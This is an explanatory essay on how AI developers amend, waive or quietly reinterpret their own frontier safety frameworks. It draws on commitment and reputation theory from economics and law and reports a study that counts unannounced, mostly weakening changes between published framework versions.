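# Precedent effects when AI companies revise or waive their own safety commitments

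## What AI safety frameworks promise and how companies change them

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it will test them for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if a model has that ability. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several smaller developers now have their own. Because the companies wrote these rules for themselves, they can also rewrite them or decide not to apply them in a particular case. All six companies named here have rewritten theirs at least once. A company that has loosened or skipped one promise may find the next one easier to loosen, rivals may take its example as permission, and outsiders may stop expecting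 such promises to hold. It is also possible that none of these effects will occur.

### The if-then structure

In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Holden Karnofsky explained the logic of these documents as an "if-then commitment", an idea he worked on with the nonprofit evaluator METR in 2023. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays release, or even further development, until they are.

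Karnofsky's running example is a chatbot that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company's ideal test would give novices the chatbot and some basic equipment and count how many produced a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so testers use easier ones, mostly questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does poorly on these is unlikely to help much with the real task, but if a model does well, someone has to judge whether it could.

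The judgement concerns a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In Karnofsky's version, a chatbot crosses the threshold if it would give a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, six months and perhaps $50,000 a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent. Past that point, the company must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice out of the chatbot. It must also make theft of the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, very unlikely, because anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse. A company that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once early tests show the model nearing the threshold.

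OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known threat. OpenAI then commits to security controls, and to safeguards against misuse before any outside release. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI then commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough. It makes these decisions using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not test scores alone. That is sensible given how rough the tests are, but it means an outsider who knows a model's score cannot be sure what OpenAI will decide.

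### Where the frameworks came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments did not include capability thresholds. Anthropic included thresholds in its own policy two months later, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had included them in their frameworks by mid-May 2024.

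Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish something similar before the next summit, in France in February 2025, though not all of them met that deadline. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their documents in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived.

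*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. The six largest efforts stood as follows in September 2026.

| Company | First version | Latest version | Versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | 2 |
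| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | 4 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | February 2026 | 2 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft), February 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | 5 |

The other six developers are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. The version counts leave out files that a company replaced at the same web address or under the same version label without giving the new text its own number. Zhu found nine such files.

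### Who can change a framework, and who checks

A company can change its own framework without outside approval, although the European Union and California now regulate how it must report a revision. Senior people in the company usually hold this power. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

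Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

Several groups check whether a company does what it promised, but none of them sees everything. Employees see the most, and both companies have channels through which staff can report a suspected breach. Anthropic also added a way to ask about one informally. Outside evaluators see what the company shows them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company. Everyone else has the published documents.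 In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. Most of these checks are voluntary too, so a company can drop them from the next version of its framework. Karnofsky thought that if-then commitments would work in the long run only with qualified outside auditors and the backing of regulation.

### Amendments, waivers, missed deadlines and reinterpretations

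A company might promise to test its strongest model for weapons knowledge every three months, and not to release any model that crosses a set threshold until safeguards are ready. It can depart from that promise in four ways.

- Amendment: the company changes the text from then on, so that "every three months" becomes "every six months".
- Waiver: the text stays in force, but the chief executive lets one model go out untested because a rival's launch is due on Monday.
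- Missed deadline: the test due in June takes place in July.
- Reinterpretation: the company decides that a preview for 50,000 paying customers is not a "release", so the promise does not cover it.

Some frameworks also contain an escape clause, which lets a company depart from a rule under conditions stated in advance. Karnofsky suggested that early frameworks let a company stop adhering if a developer outside the system were close to building more capable models. This is a competitor clause, an escape clause that relaxes a company's duties because of what its rivals have released or are about to release. A company that honestly invokes such a clause has kept its word, even if outsiders dislike the result, and the dispute is then about whether the stated conditions were met.

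These departures leave different amounts of public evidence. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an amended text, provided both stay available, and can check a missed deadline against its date. A waiver may leave no evidence outside the company unless somebody reports it, and a reinterpretation often becomes public only when an outsider complains and the company explains how it had been reading the sentence. The public record therefore contains far more about amendments than about waivers, but that doesn't mean waivers are rare.

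### Precedent effects and their audiences

A precedent effect is a change in later compliance, or in what people expect of later compliance, caused by an earlier amendment, waiver, missed deadline or reinterpretation. Causation is hard to establish. Suppose the imaginary company ships one untested model in March and another in September. The March decision may have made the September one easier, since nothing terrible had happened and the arguments were already on file. But if the company skipped both tests only because it was under the same commercial pressure each time, there is no precedent effect.

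It takes separate evidence to show that a promise got weaker, that people noticed, and that the weakening led to later non-compliance. Comparing two versions of a framework can establish only the first.

A precedent effect, if there is one, could influence three audiences. One is the same company later on, when staff who want another exception can point to the last one, and those who object have to explain why the new case is different.

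Rival companies also read each other's frameworks. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as the parallel for two of its own internal reports, and Meta's framework as a partial source for its criteria on which dangers to track. In these cases OpenAI borrowed more structure, and whether companies also copy looser terms is an open question. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. A rival's conduct can therefore affect OpenAI's safeguards through a formal rule as well as by example. However, the rule applies only when a rival releases a poorly protected system, not when it merely edits its own framework.

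Another group is outside observers, including regulators deciding whether voluntary promises are enough and members of the public deciding how much to believe. Staff also count as observers when they judge their employer's word before joining, complaining or leaving. Observers' expectations can shift even if the company's conduct stays the same. A change in conduct may also leave their expectations unaffected, most obviously if nobody outside the company knows about it.

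### Why revision is not in itself a fault

The companies said from the start that they would revise these documents. OpenAI labelled its first version "Beta", and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their frameworks as living documents. Google DeepMind's first version listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but left matching them for a later version. Without revisions, gaps like this would have remained. Karnofsky described the work on these frameworks as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

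Some of the early requirements were also impossible to meet at the time. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between the model under test and the danger level. A year later Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and that it had used observation and rough estimates instead. Other passages were unclear. As late as February 2026 the company defined one threshold as AI able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, which is probably a lower bar. Anthropic chose the first meaning in an amendment five weeks later.

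OpenAI's Critical threshold is the clearest case of a commitment that was published incomplete and had to be finished later. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near that threshold. The 2025 version still specified no Critical safeguards. In it, OpenAI promised only to halt until it had specified some, and said it expected to update the document before any model got that far. One critic noted the gap in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, it had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further. If OpenAI had specified nothing more, it would have had to stop without knowing when it could start again.

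A company that can fix a bad commitment can also drop an inconvenient one, and about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced weakened, removed or relocated them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a change is a fix or a retreat. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. In the next version, in October 2024, Anthropic clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed and poorer testing. This is plausible, since careful testing takes time, but it is the company's own explanation for relaxing a deadline it had just missed, and a three-day overrun alone doesn't justify adding three months.

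## Theory: why one exception can change what people expect next

A test that finishes three days late makes little difference to safety, but it may change what people expect of the next deadline. Most of the theory on why this could happen comes from economists who studied central banks and monopolies in the 1970s and 1980s. Political scientists later applied similar ideas to treaties, and lawyers have their own account of how past decisions affect new ones. None of them were writing about AI companies, so their results need some adapting.

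### Why a sincere promise can become tempting to break

Suppose a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But they can work out that the government will find it worthwhile to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build on the flood plain and the government provides the levees. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses this example to illustrate time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best at the outset stops being best once other people have acted on it.

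Kydland and Prescott called a policy "consistent" if, at every date, the policymaker picks whatever is best from then on, taking past decisions as given and expecting to choose the same way later. A two-period example shows why this usually turns out worse than sticking to the original plan. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period and π₂ be the government's policy in the second. People choose x₁ based partly on the π₂ they expect. The best plan takes that effect into account, since a firm commitment not to build levees in period two keeps people from building houses on the flood plain in period one. But a government that chooses again in period two ignores the effect, because x₁ has already happened. The two choices coincide only if expected policy doesn't affect what people do first, or if what they do first doesn't affect welfare.

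The same reasoning applies to inflation. Surprise inflation lowers unemployment, so a government free to decide each year will be tempted to try it. People come to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. This can happen even when policymakers are intelligent and far-sighted, because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how their decision affects what people do today. Economists still take the problem seriously. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues found a large welfare loss in their model when a central bank cannot bind itself.

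A company that promises to pause if its model becomes dangerous is in a similar position. Much of the promise's effect comes early, as researchers take jobs there, customers sign contracts, regulators hold off, and perhaps a rival feels less hurried. By the time the model crosses the threshold, all of them have already acted, and the pause will cost the company money that year. Managers who made the promise sincerely may find that keeping it is no longer their best option. The comparison with inflation isn't perfect, because a pause would also prevent harm, and that reason to pause remains however long ago the company made the promise.

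Time inconsistency explains the temptation to break a commitment, but it doesn't produce a precedent effect. People in the flood-plain story foresee the levees, so they learn nothing when the levees go up. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that gives in to temptation with a constant probability known to the public. If that probability is one in ten, people who have just watched the bank break a promise still expect it to break one in ten. An exception can change expectations only if it gives observers information about something they were unsure of.

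### What a broken promise reveals

In a game described by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, a chain store with shops in twenty towns faces a possible competitor in each town, one after another. It can start an expensive price war against a newcomer or give in. Selten showed that if all the players are rational and fully informed, fighting early won't frighten off later competitors, though common sense suggests it should. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain gives in. Everyone can foresee that, so a fight in the second-last town would achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

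Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, recovered the common-sense result by assuming that competitors see a small chance that this particular chain is "tough", meaning that it enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because fighting lets it pass for a tough one. In one of their examples, a competitor would lose as much from a fight as it would gain from entering unopposed. Believing there is a 10 percent chance that the chain is tough is enough to keep competitors out until three towns are left.

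In Kreps and Wilson's model, giving in once destroys this reputation, because they assumed that competitors would treat it as "proof" of weakness and never change their minds. They admitted that this assumption makes reputation unusually fragile, and that reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is.

Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, put the idea to work on central banks. A committed policymaker always keeps inflation at zero. An uncommitted one may do the same for a while in order to look committed. Let α be the public's probability that the policymaker is committed, and p the probability that an uncommitted one would choose zero inflation this year. After a year of zero inflation, Bayes' rule gives the new value of α:

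α(new) = α / (α + (1 − α) × p)

A year of low inflation raises α somewhat if p is less than 1, but leaves it unchanged if p is 1, because then both kinds of policymaker would have kept inflation low. A single year of high inflation reduces α to zero permanently, because a committed policymaker would never have allowed it.

Barro also found that a clean record may not make people expect better behaviour. In the later years of the model, people grow more confident that the policymaker is committed, but they also know that an uncommitted one is increasingly likely to exploit its reputation with surprise inflation while there is still time. These effects cancel out, so expected inflation stays constant, a result Barro called puzzling. An uncommitted policymaker is most likely to keep inflation low when it has a long future ahead and cares a lot about it. By extension, a company that thinks its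 next model will decide the AI race has little reason to protect its reputation for later.

### A worked example

Both models are too strict to fit AI companies, because even a company that takes its framework seriously will sometimes miss a test. In a milder version, both kinds of company make exceptions, but at different rates. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for a real developer.

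Observers think there is a 0.6 chance that a company is committed and a 0.4 chance that it is an opportunist. A committed company waives its rule on 10 percent of the occasions when the rule applies, and an opportunist waives it on 70 percent. So observers put the probability of compliance next time at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Then the company waives the rule. The chance that the company was committed and would waive the rule was 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the chance that it was an opportunist and would waive the rule was 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the company is committed falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 0.18. Expected compliance falls to about 0.41.

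A waiver lowers expectations less when the company has a good reason for it. Suppose the committed company waives only for reasons that outsiders can check, such as a breakdown at the testing laboratory, and the opportunist could offer such a reason on only 15 percent of occasions. After seeing such a waiver, observers should think the two types equally likely, because 0.6 × 0.10 and 0.4 × 0.15 both equal 0.06. Their belief that the company is committed falls only to 0.5, and expected compliance only to 0.60.

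| What observers have seen | Chance the company is committed | Expected compliance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| One kept promise | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| One waiver, reason unknown | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| One waiver with a checkable reason | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Two waivers, reasons unknown | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| One unexplained waiver, then two kept promises | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The first waiver does far more damage than the second, because observers already have little trust in the company by the time of the second. Two kept promises repair the damage and bring expected compliance slightly above where it started, whereas in Barro's model no number of kept promises would help. This difference comes entirely from assuming that even a committed company occasionally breaks a promise.

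Checkable reasons also have a drawback. If observers know that a committed company can always show its reasons, they will immediately conclude that a company that waives a commitment without showing one is an opportunist, and the compliance they expect will drop to 0.30. That would be unfair to a company whose real reason was a security problem it couldn't describe in public. Whether people discount excuses this systematically is a question for experiments.

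The exception in the example changes only what observers expect. The opportunist waives 70 percent of the time both before and after anyone notices. For an exception to also change conduct, the company must have been keeping its commitments partly to protect its reputation. In Barro's model, once the public learns that a policymaker is uncommitted, the policymaker has no reputation left to protect, and inflation is high every year afterwards. Similarly, a company that has already lost its reputation for strictness gives up less with its second waiver than it did with its first.

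These models show that a single exception can rationally cause a large loss of trust, but they can't be used to predict how large the loss would be for a given company. Kreps and Wilson found that small changes in what players know can greatly alter the result, and they suspected that a modeler could produce almost any outcome by choosing that initial uncertainty cleverly. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, made a similar complaint about the whole family of models, adding that many of them allow several outcomes and don't explain why people would settle on the best one. Barro disliked relying on differences between individual policymakers and would have preferred predictions based on institutions.

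### When a hidden waiver comes to light

Suppose the company in the example skips a test in March without disclosing it. Observers think it kept its promise and raise their expectation of compliance from 0.66 to 0.79. In September a former employee tells a journalist about the skipped test. Observers then take back the credit they gave in March and also count the waiver, so their expectation falls from 0.79 to 0.41. An open waiver in March would also have lowered it to 0.41, but the fall would have been smaller, from 0.66, and would have come six months earlier.

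Hiding a waiver may also count against the company. If a committed company hides one in five of its waivers and an opportunistic one hides four in five, observers who discover a hidden waiver would lower their estimate of the chance that the company is committed to about 0.05, and their estimate of expected compliance to 0.33. But observers who can't tell an accidental omission from a cover-up will judge some honest companies too severely.

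Discovering a hidden waiver also casts doubt on the rest of the company's record. In the original example, one kept promise raised the probability that the company is the committed type from 0.60 to 0.82. If observers decide that half of all waivers stay hidden, an apparently kept promise raises it only to 0.69, because the promise may not have been kept. The company therefore loses some of the credit for tests it did carry out. Its rivals may lose some too, if people conclude that hiding waivers is normal in the industry.

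The waiver could have affected staff before outsiders learned of it. Staff who knew about the March decision could have cited it in April, when public trust had risen because outsiders thought the company had kept its promise. A study of public trust around the date of the waiver would find no damage and would miss any effect on staff.

### Exceptions that keep a rule alive

The exceptions discussed so far have only done damage, but a rule that allows none may not last, because keeping it will eventually do more harm than anyone is willing to accept. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a 1992 paper by the economist Susanne Lohmann, models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The government can overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. When a shock to the economy is small, overruling isn't worth the penalty,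 so the banker can be strict. When the shock is very large, the banker gives way because the government would otherwise step in. The bank therefore responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. People can still expect strictness in an ordinary year, because the penalty prevents trivial exceptions.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked how large that cost should be. In their model, two countries agree to keep trade barriers low, but each faces unpredictable bursts of lobbying. Without an escape clause, cheating ends cooperation for good, so the agreement survives only if both countries value future cooperation more than the largest possible gain from cheating.

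With an escape clause, a country can raise its barriers for one period, pay a penalty k and return to the agreement. It does this whenever the gain from higher barriers exceeds k, provided that k is no higher than a limit K, above which leaving for good is better than paying to stay. If k is very low, countries escape constantly and the agreement achieves little. If k is above K, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. The best penalty is somewhere in between. Rosendorff and Milner add that countries may never sign an agreement without an escape clause.

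Their evidence comes from world trade rules. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the less burdensome antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. The escape clause and antidumping rules aren't perfect substitutes, because only an antidumping case alleges unfair pricing, but the difference in use is so large that the clause's heavier burden probably explains a good part of it. Governments also avoided the clause by pressing exporters into "voluntary" limits on their sales. When negotiators rewrote the rules in the 1990s, they banned these arrangements and made the formal clause less burdensome to use.

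An AI company with a very strict framework may behave the same way. If an official waiver requires board approval and a public notice, managers may prefer to reinterpret the rule quietly, which requires neither.

OpenAI's competitor clause has some of the features that Rosendorff and Milner recommend, since the company must announce that it is using the clause and stay more protective than the rival. But the penalty in their model works because the other country can see whether it has been accepted and will retaliate if it hasn't. Nobody can retaliate like this against a company for breaking its own framework, and the company can amend the conditions whenever it likes. Kydland and Prescott worried about rules that are too easy to change. They wanted simple rules, so that everybody would notice a departure, and suggested that changes might take effect only after two years, except in emergencies.

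### The earlier decision as a reason for the next

Lawyers can explain why an exception spreads without appealing to doubts about character. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (Schauer 2007) distinguishes following a precedent from arguing by analogy. Someone who argues by analogy picks an earlier case because it is persuasive, whereas a precedent binds even a judge who thinks the earlier decision was a mistake. *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Edmundson 2008) calls the prior decision "itself a reason", however good or bad the thinking behind it. Schauer's earlier article *Precedent* (1987) considers how precedent affects the court that sets it. That court knows that later courts will look back at its decision, and this can be a reason to refuse a favour that seems harmless on its own.

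A safety committee doesn't have to follow its old waivers the way a court follows precedent, but it may still feel some pressure to treat like cases alike. The effect of that pressure depends on which cases count as alike. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* points out that any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so somebody has to choose which respects matter. In a company, that choice may be set by the written reason for the first exception. If the company says it skipped a test because the model was a minor update to one tested last month, the reason applies to few later cases, but if it says the launch was urgent, the reason applies to nearly all of them.

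In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh catalogued several ways a first step can make a second more likely. The first step can lower the cost of the second. A city that installs street cameras for a limited purpose has already paid for most of a much broader surveillance system. Similarly, an AI company that builds a fast approval route for one urgent launch has it ready for the next. The first step can also change attitudes, because people often assume that whatever the rules allow must be acceptable. Finally, people rarely bother to fight a small change, so a series of small changes can alter a policy substantially without much resistance. This last mechanism partly resembles the "normalisation of deviance" that sociologists identified as a cause of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

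These mechanisms can operate even if everybody is honest and nobody outside is watching. But a bad result from the first exception may make people stricter, and a committee that fears a slippery slope may refuse requests it would otherwise have granted. Volokh's catalogue is useful for knowing what to look for, but it is not evidence that a particular company is on a slippery slope.

### Precedent or just the same pressure twice

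A company that skips two tests under the same competitive pressure might have skipped the second even if it had run the first. A sequence of exceptions is therefore not enough to show that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

Observers' expectations can't settle the matter either. In the worked example, suppose instead that the market has a 0.6 chance of being calm and a 0.4 chance of being fiercely competitive, and that every company, whatever its character, waives 10 percent of the time in a calm market and 70 percent in a fierce one. After one waiver, the chance that the market is calm falls to 0.18 and expected compliance falls to 0.41, the same figure as in the original version. If the market stays as it is, observers are right to expect more waivers, even though the first waiver did not cause the second. They should, however, also expect less compliance from every other company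 in the market, including those that haven't waived anything.

Rosendorff and Milner assume that each country's shocks are independent, but mention in a note that a price change could increase lobbying in both countries at once. Similarly, if two AI companies relax their safeguards in the same month, one may be copying the other, or both may be reacting to a third company's new model.

Several observations would help to separate precedent from pressure, though none is decisive alone.

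- Exceptions continue after the pressure eases. If the rival's launch flops and the company still skips its tests, competition is a poor explanation. A company that was careless from the start would do the same, so the comparison needs a record from before the first exception.
- Decision-makers cite the earlier exception. Minutes that say "we allowed this in March" show that people used it as an argument, although they may have wanted the waiver anyway and been looking for cover. The evidence is much better if someone who opposed the March decision approves the next one because of it.
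- Similar companies diverge after only one of them has made an exception. If two companies had equally good records and faced the same market, and only the one that waived a test goes on to miss more, precedent becomes more plausible. But something made that company go first, and the same thing may explain what followed.
- The first exception had an accidental cause. A fire at an outside testing laboratory has nothing to do with either competition or the company's character. If the company tests less reliably long after the laboratory has reopened, the first exception is a likely cause.

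Outsiders can look for divergence in published records if the companies report their exceptions. Meeting minutes and internal messages would be more direct evidence, but they rarely become public unless someone leaks them or a court orders their release.

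## Comparing published versions: what changed and what was not announced

Unlike minutes and internal messages, the frameworks are public, and Zhu has compared their versions more systematically than anyone else so far. *Silent Revision* tracks individual promises from one version to the next and checks whether the company announced each change. Researchers can also use the results to look for a slide, in which a company gives up more at each revision than at the one before, as might happen if early exceptions made later ones easier.

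### How Zhu traced the commitments

Seven of the twelve developers in the study had published at least two labelled versions, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full, comparing individual commitments. A commitment is any sentence in which the company undertakes to do something, however weakly, so "we will test" and "we may consider testing" both count. So does a plain description such as "we test every model", which Zhu treats as the strongest kind of promise. The twelve pairs yielded 710 entries.

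For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that covers the same thing. Zhu then classified the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or moved to a list of non-binding recommendations. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Zhu also searched the newer version for added commitments.

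The results include only material changes. A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "aim to" is material, as is changing "aim to" to "may". Deleting an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because every item on such a list is guaranteed, but deleting one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

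Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. That account could be a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every difference). For example, Microsoft's 2025 framework promised a discussion of possible improvements to the framework every six months, and the 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months. Microsoft's changelog lists "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled. Zhu calls this change partly announced. A change is announced if the reader could also tell its direction, and silent if the account doesn't identify it even as part of a group.

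A "silent" change is one the company did not announce, whatever its motive and whether or not anyone noticed. Anyone can find such a change by comparing the two versions, and a nonprofit called The Midas Project keeps a public log of such edits.

### How much the companies announced

Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't:

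strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 24/42 (0.57), and the lenient rate is 10/42 (0.24). One of the ten unmentioned changes concerns outside access. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. In the 2025 version, it promises to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only when this is "available and feasible". None of the twelve items in the changelog covers this change.

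| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
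| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient one. The other four pairs have no rate because they all belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. The strict rate is more useful to an auditor who needs to know whether a particular promise still stands, and the lenient rate to someone who only wants to know which parts of a document to reread. Both rates were lower when Zhu used a coarser unit and grouped the changes by section of the document. Of those groups, 49 percent were silent on the strict reading and 20 percent on the lenient one.

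Longer announcements were not always more complete. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite in more than 14,000 words but did not announce, or only partly announced, two thirds of the changes. One of these changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind explained its April 2026 revision in 358 words, as a list of six items, and had the lowest strict rate in the study. Companies that listed more items generally had lower rates, but Microsoft also listed six and had the highest rate, and eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

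A redline works better than a prose announcement. Zhu traced a thirteenth pair of versions, from Anthropic's April 2026 revision, for which the company had published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two prose accounts omitted one and only partly announced another. However, a redline marks a corrected typo in the same way as a dropped promise, so readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it didn't publish one for its largest rewrite, in February 2026. Zhu would like the law to require companies to list every material change.

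### How reliable the rates are

Zhu designed the coding rules alone, and no other person coded the commitments independently. Claude helped with the first pass, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks, with Zhu settling disputes. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the comparison. I see no sign that using Claude favoured Anthropic, whose two largest revisions have some of the highest shares of weakened commitments in the study, but a check by human coders would be useful.

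The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On that last question, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's codes on a sample of fifty entries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion.

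Most of the disagreement was about vague mentions. After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 percent and the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. The strict rate is therefore fairly stable, but the lenient rate depends heavily on how much credit a coder gives a company for a vague mention.

### Weakened commitments and how companies reported them

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. No single company accounts for the result, since the share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out. Excluding the changes that went in both directions lowers the share to 70 percent.

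These figures leave out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With the additions included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes. Not every addition is a strengthening, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do also counts as an addition. Zhu also doesn't weight changes by importance, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as holding an internal discussion once a year instead of twice. The count shows that companies mostly loosened the promises they revised, but not whether a framework as a whole became weaker.

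Companies were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). If every change were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but changes in the same revision aren't, because they share a changelog and usually the same writers.

Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two traced revisions but announced most of the strengthenings. Without DeepMind, the figures are 65 and 59 percent. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but some comparisons rest on few cases. OpenAI's revision contains only two strengthenings, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite contains only four.

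On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. So companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that it had become stronger. Microsoft, for example, described a weakening as "adjusting".

### Two explanations for the gaps

One of two explanations Zhu considers from the sociology of organisations is structural secrecy, an idea Diane Vaughan developed to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, each group of specialists sees only its own work, so nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have built up. In the case of a safety framework, the people who write the changelog would describe the changes they had in mind, theme by theme, and overlook the individual promises that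 changed along the way. That would explain why companies so often announce a group of changes without the details, but not why weakenings should be harder to spot than strengthenings.

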